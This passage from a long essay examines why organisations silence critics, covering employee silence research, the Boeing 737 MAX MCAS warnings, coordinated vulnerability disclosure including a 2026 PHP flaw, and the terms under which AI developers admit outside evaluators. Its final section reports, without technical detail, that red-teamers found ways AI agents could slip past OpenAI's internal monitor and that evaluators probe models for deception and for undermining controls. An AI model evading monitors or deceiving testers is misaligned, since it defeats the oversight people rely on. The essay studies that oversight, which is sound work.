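The belief that speaking up is pointless can spread in a similar way. If managers ignore a few suggestions about one policy, staff may decide that managers ignore all suggestions. Morrison and Milliken put much of the blame on managers, who often find criticism from employees threatening and may assume that the critic is selfish or has misunderstood. Managers may then mistake the resulting silence for agreement. If they ask for honest opinions, they can still get carefully filtered ones, because repeating the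 question will not win over employees who have learned to distrust it.

This theory describes how silence develops, but the evidence Morrison and Milliken give for it is mostly about how common silence is. In a magazine survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* summarises a later study, from 2003, in which Milliken, Morrison and a colleague interviewed 40 employees and 85% reported staying silent about a problem at work. That criterion is easy to meet, because almost anyone who has worked for a few years has kept quiet about something. Neither figure measures how many people fall silent after one colleague's dismissal, which would be the most useful thing to know.

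If the theory is right, what the remaining staff believe about why a critic was dismissed affects them more than the employer's actual reason. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety team members could discourage their colleagues from speaking up even if the company's account is accurate, particularly while its specific reasons remain secret.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea,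 killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) set out what people at Boeing had known, following an 18-month investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. However, the report's account of who knew what draws largely on Boeing's own emails and test records.

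In November 2012, two Boeing pilots practised responding to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. One reacted in about four seconds, the time the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, expects a pilot to need. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether Boeing should design the system assuming that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

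In December 2015, another engineer asked whether Boeing was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The following March, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft at low speeds. On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot's attempts to adjust the controls, and the same engineer raised concerns again. When someone asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a meeting a week later, staff concluded that they did not need a redesign to deal with false readings. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected pilots to manage the problem with familiar techniques.

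Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016. Teal told the committee he had not known that it relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He learned of the ten-second test only while preparing for his interview in 2020. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme and also approved the redesign, did not know about the test result either. Teal said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

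Several pressures discouraged Boeing employees from drawing attention to MCAS. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training, a discount that could have totalled between $200 million and nearly $400 million across Southwest's orders and options. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, if Boeing presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Staff agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind people of the schedule, and Boeing later rewarded Teal with stock options for keeping to it.

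The engineers who worried about MCAS did speak up, but mostly to colleagues at their own level, and their questions went no further. Some of the people who knew most also had a duty to the regulator, the FAA, as authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check the company's work on the agency's behalf. At least four of these representatives knew about the ten-second test, and one had asked the question about the single sensor. The committee found no sign that they told the FAA about any of this. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents containing the test result, and the committee accepted that the rules did not require Boeing to share the result itself.

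In November 2016, Boeing surveyed more than 520 people in the unit that did this work. Of the representatives who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood the process for reporting pressure, but people who understand the process may still be afraid to use it. A draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff in 2020 found both beliefs that Morrison and Milliken describe. About half (49%) thought safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report them.

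Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Engineers on a new aircraft ask thousands of questions, and an inquiry with 600,000 pages of records will find the ones that turned out to matter. The reply that MCAS would shut down was probably an honest mistake, but Boeing could have checked it. The House committee found that Boeing did not analyse what a single failure would do after the redesign, and its simulator tests left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing also thought the ten-second measurement worth repeating six times. Analysing the failure of one sensor would have cost very little compared with the discount that Boeing had promised Southwest.

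The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, and it was still grounded 18 months later.

### Mistaken and self-serving complaints

The most persistent critic in the Boeing case may have warned about problems that did not cause the crashes. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, warned that exhausted staff and schedule pressure were making the aircraft unsafe, and recommended stopping production. Pierson testified that when he said the armed forces would stop in such circumstances, the head of the 737 programme replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization". He wrote to Boeing's board in February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash, and received no answer. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. Muilenburg said that Boeing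 had looked into Pierson's concerns, added some quality checks and found that it had already dealt with certain issues, though Pierson denies that the company ever reported back to him.

Many complaints are weaker than Pierson's. Stubben and Welch note that a failing employee who expects to be fired might make a frivolous report to gain legal protection as a whistleblower. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied lawsuits in which whistleblowers accused companies of defrauding the US government and stood to receive part of any money recovered. Only 30% of these cases ended in a settlement, and many of the rest may have been unfounded. This figure is only a rough guide to how many complaints are true, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid the expense of fighting it, and a true accusation can fail for lack of proof. Complaints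 made to a manager, without the prospect of a reward, may also be more or less reliable than these lawsuits.

Even if most internal complaints are wrong, the earlier example of the $1 million test still applies. Frequent false warnings are a good reason to investigate cheaply before acting, but they justify refusing to hear complaints only if the real problems are also minor.

An employee's self-interest is weak evidence that a complaint is false. About five of the 17 named whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample were involved in wrongful dismissal suits. The researchers could not tell whether these employees had lost their jobs for raising the problem internally or had exposed it to get revenge. Each company later paid at least $3 million to settle or went bankrupt, so these employees' complaints were useful even if they wanted revenge.

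Half of the whistleblowers in Heese and colleagues' study had told their company before they went to the government. They were less likely to report internally first at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Large rewards for whistleblowing might also leave employees less informed. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which managers who fear being reported by staff tell them less about defects.

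An employer can reasonably punish someone who knowingly makes a false accusation. Punishing honest mistakes is much riskier, because employees rarely have proof when they first notice a problem. If an engineer is 70% sure that a part is unsafe, the company should want to hear about it. But if it punishes everyone whose warning turns out to be wrong, the engineer has a 30% chance of being punished for speaking up, and may wait for better evidence.

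## How did software companies come to accept outside security researchers?

Outside security researchers are in a stronger position than most employees because they can often demonstrate a flaw on an ordinary copy of the product, and the maker can't fire them. The maker can still sue them, and for years many companies did so or threatened to. Many large software makers now invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay those who find them.

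### Two attempts to keep a flaw quiet

While working for Internet Security Systems (ISS), a network protection firm, Michael Lynn found that an attacker could take full control of Cisco's routers, which carry much of the internet's traffic. He was due to explain this at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 27 July 2005. According to Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*, Cisco persuaded ISS to cancel the talk at the last minute, and Cisco employees ripped Lynn's paper out of every printed copy of the conference proceedings. ISS ordered Lynn to speak about something else, but he resigned and gave the original talk.

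Cisco went to court, arguing that the information was a trade secret and that Lynn had obtained it illegally by taking its software apart. The two sides settled within about a day. The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005) reports that Lynn had to hand over all his materials and agree not to spread the information further. The conference organisers accepted a similar ban. Black Hat later said that it had spent more than three months dealing with lawyers and that Cisco and ISS dropped the suit only after all of Black Hat's files on the talk were wiped.

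Cisco had a better case than the torn-out pages suggest. Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) said that the company did not object to Lynn finding a flaw, only to his publicizing details that could help attackers without following the established process. Cisco also said it had repaired the flaw in versions of its software released since April, according to eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*. But a repair protects only the customers who install it, and customers who don't know how serious a flaw is have little reason to hurry. The permanent ban came too late, because an audience had already heard the talk and copies of the slides were appearing online. Lynn was fairly generous about the companies' motives, saying that they "had to do what's right for their shareholders" (quoted in Schneier's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*,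 2005).

Volkswagen blocked the publication of research on car security for two years. Roel Verdult, Baris Ege and Flavio Garcia had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops a car from starting without its own key. They told the system's manufacturer in November 2012, according to a passage from their paper quoted by SOLV, and planned to publish the following August. Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. Communications of the ACM reports that the company could sue in England because Garcia had moved from the Netherlands to the University of Birmingham that February. Thales, a French defence group, joined the claim, and the High Court ruled for the two companies on 25 June.

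Motor Law's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) sets out the judge's reasoning. English courts are supposed to be "exceedingly slow" to block a publication before trial unless the claimant will probably win. The judge thought Volkswagen and Thales probably would, and that the risk of widespread car theft outweighed academic freedom. The researchers had worked out the secret algorithm from software already on sale, with a disclaimer suggesting that the seller knew it could help criminals. A thief could in principle have done the same, though few thieves have the necessary skill in cryptography.

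The researchers could have published a version without the most sensitive details. Engadget's *UK court sides with Volkswagen on security concerns over key pairing* reports that Garcia refused, saying the public had a right to see the weaknesses in systems it relied on. Verdult spoke at the conference in August 2013 but could not discuss the flaw. USENIX, which runs the conference, published the paper in August 2015. Press reports at the time said the agreed version left out a single sentence.

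Volkswagen's position had some merit, since it had less than three months' notice and could not repair millions of cars with a download. But the lawsuit also publicized the problem. In July 2013, *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack* (Satter, 2013) informed readers around the world that millions of Volkswagens were at risk. By 2015 the researchers understood that measures existed against some of the attacks they had described, but it isn't clear that the injunction contributed to them. Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013) called the order a blow to progress in vehicle security because it kept other researchers from learning from the paper.

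### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between immediate publication and indefinite silence. It usually has four steps.

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker, or to a body such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT), which passes reports on to the companies affected.
2. The researcher or the coordinator sets a date for publication. CERT's standard period is 45 days, and Google's team of flaw-hunters, Project Zero, normally allows 90.
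3. The maker reproduces the flaw, then writes and tests a repair. If other companies build the software into their own products, it may give them the repair early, under an embargo.
4. The maker releases the repair to everyone, and the researcher publishes the finding.

The deadline gives the researcher leverage because publication is due even if the repair isn't ready. Suppose a repair would cost the maker $200,000 and an attack using the flaw would cost it $1 million. If the flaw stays secret, the chance of an attack in the coming year is 5%, so the expected loss is $50,000 and the maker prefers to wait. If the researcher is going to publish in 90 days, and publication would raise that chance to 50%, the expected loss becomes $500,000 and the repair is worth making. A researcher who promised to say nothing until the repair was ready would leave the maker free to wait.

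The threat of publication works only if the maker believes it. An injunction like Volkswagen's removes the threat, and so does a contract that lets the company decide when the researcher may speak. If the maker misses the deadline, publication exposes its customers to attack, and they may bear most of the harm. A deadline also can't produce a quick repair when none exists, as with a chip inside a car.

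### Do companies repair public flaws faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether publicizing a flaw speeds up its repair. The study combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws, to measure how long software vendors took to release a repair, or patch, before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 2% daily chance of patching a secret flaw would have an even chance of patching it within about 34 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 5%, that would fall to about 14 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors, which publish their code, patched faster than others.

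The size of the effect is uncertain because flaws don't become public at random. A researcher may publish a flaw because the vendor is ignoring the report, in which case slow vendors will have more public flaws. The estimate also misses some of the effect of disclosure deadlines, because it counts a patch rushed out the day before publication as a response to a private report, even though the vendor was responding to the threat of disclosure.

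The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had made available. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones, possibly because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the post concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch, or 63% in a later version, though it noted that the model fitted the data poorly.

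Even that conclusion is doubtful, because the blog's interpretation of its own model seems to be backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient normally means a faster patch. On that reading, vendors patched flaws of average severity faster after private reports than after public ones in 2001 and 2002, but more slowly in 2003. Arora and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight than the blog's, but it describes the software industry of more than twenty years ago, and the exact multiple may not hold today.

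### Paying strangers to find flaws

A bug bounty is a reward that a company offers to anyone who reports a valid flaw in its products. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered bounties in 1995, but they stayed rare until Google, Facebook and others adopted them around 2010. Unlike a bookmaker, which pays for a skilled customer's information by losing bets, a software company sets the price itself and pays once per flaw. That payment is usually far less than an attack would cost, so the company has much less reason to regret dealing with someone well informed.

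From 18 April to 12 May 2016, the US Defense Department ran a pilot called Hack the Pentagon, which let vetted outsiders attack five of its public websites and rewarded them for finding flaws. More than 1,400 people registered, and over 250 of them submitted at least one report. The department judged 138 of the reported flaws to be valid, new and eligible for a reward. The pilot cost about $150,000, or about $1,100 per eligible flaw. Roughly half of the money went to the hackers, who received an average of a little over $500 per flaw.

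Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, said that hiring a firm to do comparable work would have cost more than $1 million. This was the department's own estimate, and the two services are not quite the same. People working for bounties choose what to look at and tend to favour flaws that are quick to find, whereas a hired firm can work methodically and see a system's internal design. Still, 138 flaws in under a month is a good return on $150,000. Later that year the department adopted a standing policy that let anyone report flaws in its public websites without fear of prosecution, as long as they followed its rules.

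### Why exclusion stopped paying

Microsoft's history shows several of the pressures on software companies. In 2001 a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Code Red infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw in Microsoft's server software. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many customers had not installed it. That October Scott Culp, a manager at Microsoft's security response centre, published an essay blaming "information anarchy", his term for researchers publishing enough detail for others to build attacks. The details did help attackers, but large customers were tired of worms regardless of who was at fault. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features, and in 2013 Microsoft began paying its own bounties to researchers.

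A company gains from silencing a researcher only if the flaw then stays secret. Cisco and Volkswagen found that legal action attracts attention. Attackers can also find the flaw themselves, in which case the company has only kept the warning from its customers. Banks and hospitals have good reason to ask a software supplier how it handles reports of flaws, and they may object if it sues the people who send them.

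The law changed too. In 2015 the US Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions to part of copyright law, approved one for good-faith security research, including research on cars. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency ordered civilian federal agencies to publish policies for receiving reports of flaws. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. To qualify, researchers must be testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to make such products safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner.

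The policy binds only federal prosecutors. States can still bring charges under their own laws, and a company can still sue. The policy is therefore narrower than the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed for AI research.

It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. Bounties spread well before the Justice Department acted, so its policy can't explain much of the change. It may, however, have encouraged research that earlier threats had deterred. Companies also had a simpler reason to prefer bounties, since paying for a report let them set conditions.

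### Buying silence

Those conditions often include confidentiality. Requiring the researcher to wait for the repair before publishing is ordinary coordinated disclosure, but a company that forbids publication without its consent, even after the deadline, can pay the researcher a small sum and leave the flaw unfixed.

In 2017 Kevin Finisterre told the drone maker DJI that it had left sensitive credentials exposed online. DJI offered him a $30,000 bounty, but he objected to the agreement it wanted him to sign. He said it restricted what he could say and did not protect him from legal action. DJI also sent him a letter that mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He gave up the money and published his account. DJI replied that its terms were standard for protecting confidential data, and called him a hacker who had refused to agree to them.

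In 2016 two hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and did not tell the public for a year. A jury later convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The case shows how a company can use a bounty to conceal a breach from a regulator, although the hackers were thieves rather than informed critics.

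Legal threats have not disappeared, and protection varies by country. A policy written for prosecutors in the United States does not protect researchers in Germany. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he discovered that software from Modern Solution had exposed the data of nearly 700,000 customers. The court held that he committed a crime by using a password he had found in the program to look at the database.

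### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, a serious flaw in PHP, a free programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, severely tested coordinated disclosure. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, after the project's first external security audit in years. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and nobody had shown that an attack was possible. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation called "a structural failure".

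On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The PHP team then made the repair its top priority and released it 71 days later. A proven attack and outsiders waiting to publish evidently led the team to prioritize the work when an internal suspicion with no deadline had not, though the data don't show how much was due to the deadline and how much to the proof. The team had paid attention to the audit and had not shut anyone out, but it had failed to act on what it learned.

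The embargo broke on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' reference numbers began circulating on forums and social media without technical details, Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure*. A forum user who was unaware of the restrictions later admitted to the leak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. On the evening of 20 October, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, then deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day but did not publish immediately, because distributors were still preparing the fix for their users.

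*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) recounts how Chainguard, a software security company, released repaired versions more than six hours before the embargo was due to end. Dan Lorenc, its chief executive, said that other vendors had confirmed real attacks. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation's board replied that they had seen only probing. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ended whenever anyone probed would never last. Lorenc could answer that customers who got the repair early were safer, but an early repair also gives attackers something to study while everyone else is still exposed.

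Nearly 100 vendors knew about the flaw before it was made public. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Telling fewer vendors would have made a leak less likely but left more websites without a fix on the day of the announcement.

Lorenc's account of how Chainguard found the flaw provides the strongest new argument for secrecy. On 16 October one of the original researchers told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the problem using its own tools and a leading AI model, which it simply asked to look for bad vulnerabilities. If a hint is enough, even a leak without technical details is dangerous. Chainguard is a security company and knew there was something to find, so the average criminal would probably have taken longer. But AI also makes silence riskier, because an attacker with the same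 tools may not need a hint. Calif and OpenAI found the same problem on the same day, which suggests this is possible, although their work was not entirely separate, because Calif was auditing PHP as part of a programme run by OpenAI.

The damage was smaller than many had feared. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) admits expecting a wave of mass hacking that did not come. Whittaker credits coordinated disclosure, which got fixes to the biggest web hosts first, but also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

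Attackers did compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release, and Whittaker cites Amazon's finding that some attackers exploited the flaws before the embargo ended. The Foundation said it had identified no working attack by the time of the release. A smaller embargo might have helped if the attackers stole the details, but they may have found the flaws on their own, in which case keeping the researchers quiet would have made matters worse.

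Accepting outside reports also takes up a lot of a small team's time. Between 1 July and 21 October the PHP security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before the team reaches a verdict. AI has made reports easier to write. It also helps with sorting them, but a person still makes every decision. A team with this workload may have to ignore some reporters, and it will sometimes ignore people whose reports are valid.

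If AI helps attackers find flaws sooner, a 90-day deadline becomes more dangerous. When attackers have a 5% chance of finding a given flaw within a year, they have only about a 1% chance of finding it within 90 days. If the yearly chance rises to 50%, the 90-day chance rises to about 16%. That favours shorter deadlines, but a hurried repair can fail. In November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete repair in October.

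## How do AI developers treat outside testers and researchers?

The researchers who embarrassed Cisco and Volkswagen worked with software that anyone could get. People can probe a released AI model in much the same way, by typing prompts into it. But to test a model that is still in training or used only inside the company, they need an invitation from the developer, who sets the terms.

### From finished models to internal ones

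According to Apollo Research, outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using it for a long time. A tester who can only send prompts also learns little about the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

Anthropic offered more in 2025, when METR reviewed the company's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR read an unredacted copy and a draft of a review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and it questioned key employees in writing and in interviews. This access let METR check the company's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

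From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR took a similar approach with four developers at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing its evaluation, but this time no company could block the report. METR sent out a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy.

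Any participant that had not yet approved the use of its confidential information could have left without METR telling the public. If METR had started with six companies and the two with the weakest safeguards had dropped out, readers would have seen the same list of four names, with no sign that anyone had left. This makes it very hard to tell why xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not on the list. METR may never have invited xAI, or xAI may have declined or left halfway through.

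METR acknowledges that it offered the silent exit partly because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. Those relationships also influenced smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR itself lists these omissions among the effects of needing the companies' goodwill, although any careful author would cut a weak claim. METR is somewhat like the stock analysts whom managers stop calling on after a hostile question, since a developer that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next.

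### Working inside the companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also let testers work inside their companies. METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its AI agents, after an Anthropic employee suggested it. METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and says the company has fixed some of the flaws.

METR then made a longer visit to Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR contributed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

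From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI opened its own monitoring system to two outsiders, one employed by METR and one by Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI safety (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, as well as the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports that they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

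The pair found several ways an AI agent could have avoided the monitor, and METR published that conclusion in October. OpenAI's staff had already spotted one of the gaps and closed it while the pair were there. The company later told METR that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on the systems it relies on, but METR has not checked this.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much shorter. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but the data they first received was too limited, and OpenAI invited them back twice. Six days is little time to investigate an event that lasted several days and involved many agents, though OpenAI could have refused the extra visits.

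### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced its first four groups of "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research has the largest known role. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR chooses what to look for, within the access it has agreed with OpenAI.

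Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab accepts no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

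Goodfire, by contrast, studies what happens inside a model as it works, and OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own staff, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make the models safer, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI's claims are true.

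All of this falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees. She adds that none can read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

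A company has ordinary reasons to keep outsiders from reading its Slack messages, which contain personnel matters, legal advice and commercial secrets. But engineers who doubt a safety test are more likely to say so in a chat with a colleague than in a formal document. At Boeing, much of the evidence about the MCAS software came from internal emails that the company had not expected outsiders to read.

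The rule about conversations is harder to defend. OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may interview. If anybody else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI has to be involved before they discuss anything of substance. The rule protects confidential information, but it also means engineers can't raise concerns with Apollo without the company finding out, which would most discourage those with concerns that managers don't want to hear.

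By 4 December, Apollo was warning that OpenAI's limits on its access might affect its results. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it if they did. An inconclusive result in Apollo's final report would not be evidence that the models are safe.

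### What a developer may take out

In all these exercises, the developer could keep some information out of the public report. The terms differed most on whether the tester could tell readers that something was missing.

| Tester and developer | Length | What the developer may remove | What the tester may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 4 weeks | Any non-public information about itself | METR mentioned removals that it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
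| Rein and Kaufman at OpenAI | 3 weeks | Anything it considers confidential or sensitive | They had no right to describe removals without OpenAI's consent |
| METR at Anthropic, on the pace of research | 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect its conclusions |
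| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Non-public information, and all results about models used only internally | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Rein and Kaufman had the deepest access to a working safety system but the weakest rights to talk about it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains that METR agreed in advance to publish only a brief account. The full report was 61 pages long, and the leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version with OpenAI's redactions. A detailed public list of ways to evade a monitor would help anyone who wanted to evade it, and could end up in the training data of future models. That risk justifies withholding the details, but it doesn't explain why the testers could not freely say which kinds of information OpenAI had withheld.

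METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

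This is a better reason than commercial secrecy alone. If a company has found a way to do AI research twice as fast, people who worry about the pace of AI don't want the method published. But METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret the evidence, much of which had several plausible readings. Other experts might reach a different conclusion from METR's, but they can't see the evidence.

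In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that when an outside evaluator gives a verdict without evidence, the public has to trust the evaluator's judgment as well as the company's. In accounting, an auditor can certify a company's books because accountants broadly agree on how to keep them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could simply confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, but writes in a personal capacity.

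METR's visit nonetheless revealed information that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

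A figure of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public sentence was accurate, but it sounded more confident than the private one. METR said so publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had let METR read its private doubts and publish a disagreement based on them, which a company intent on silencing METR would be unlikely to do.

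Transluce's agreement has a more worrying gap. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If it found that a released model deceived its testers in 1% of trials and an internal one did so in 10%, the public would hear only about the 1%. A complete copy of its findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the 10% figure would at least reach people who have some authority over the company and are outside the research teams. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to that committee, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

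### Researchers without an invitation

Independent researchers have no redactions to negotiate, because nobody has agreed to show them anything confidential, but they lack permission to test the models. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called for a safe harbor in 2024 because terms of service forbade much of this testing and researchers risked losing their accounts.

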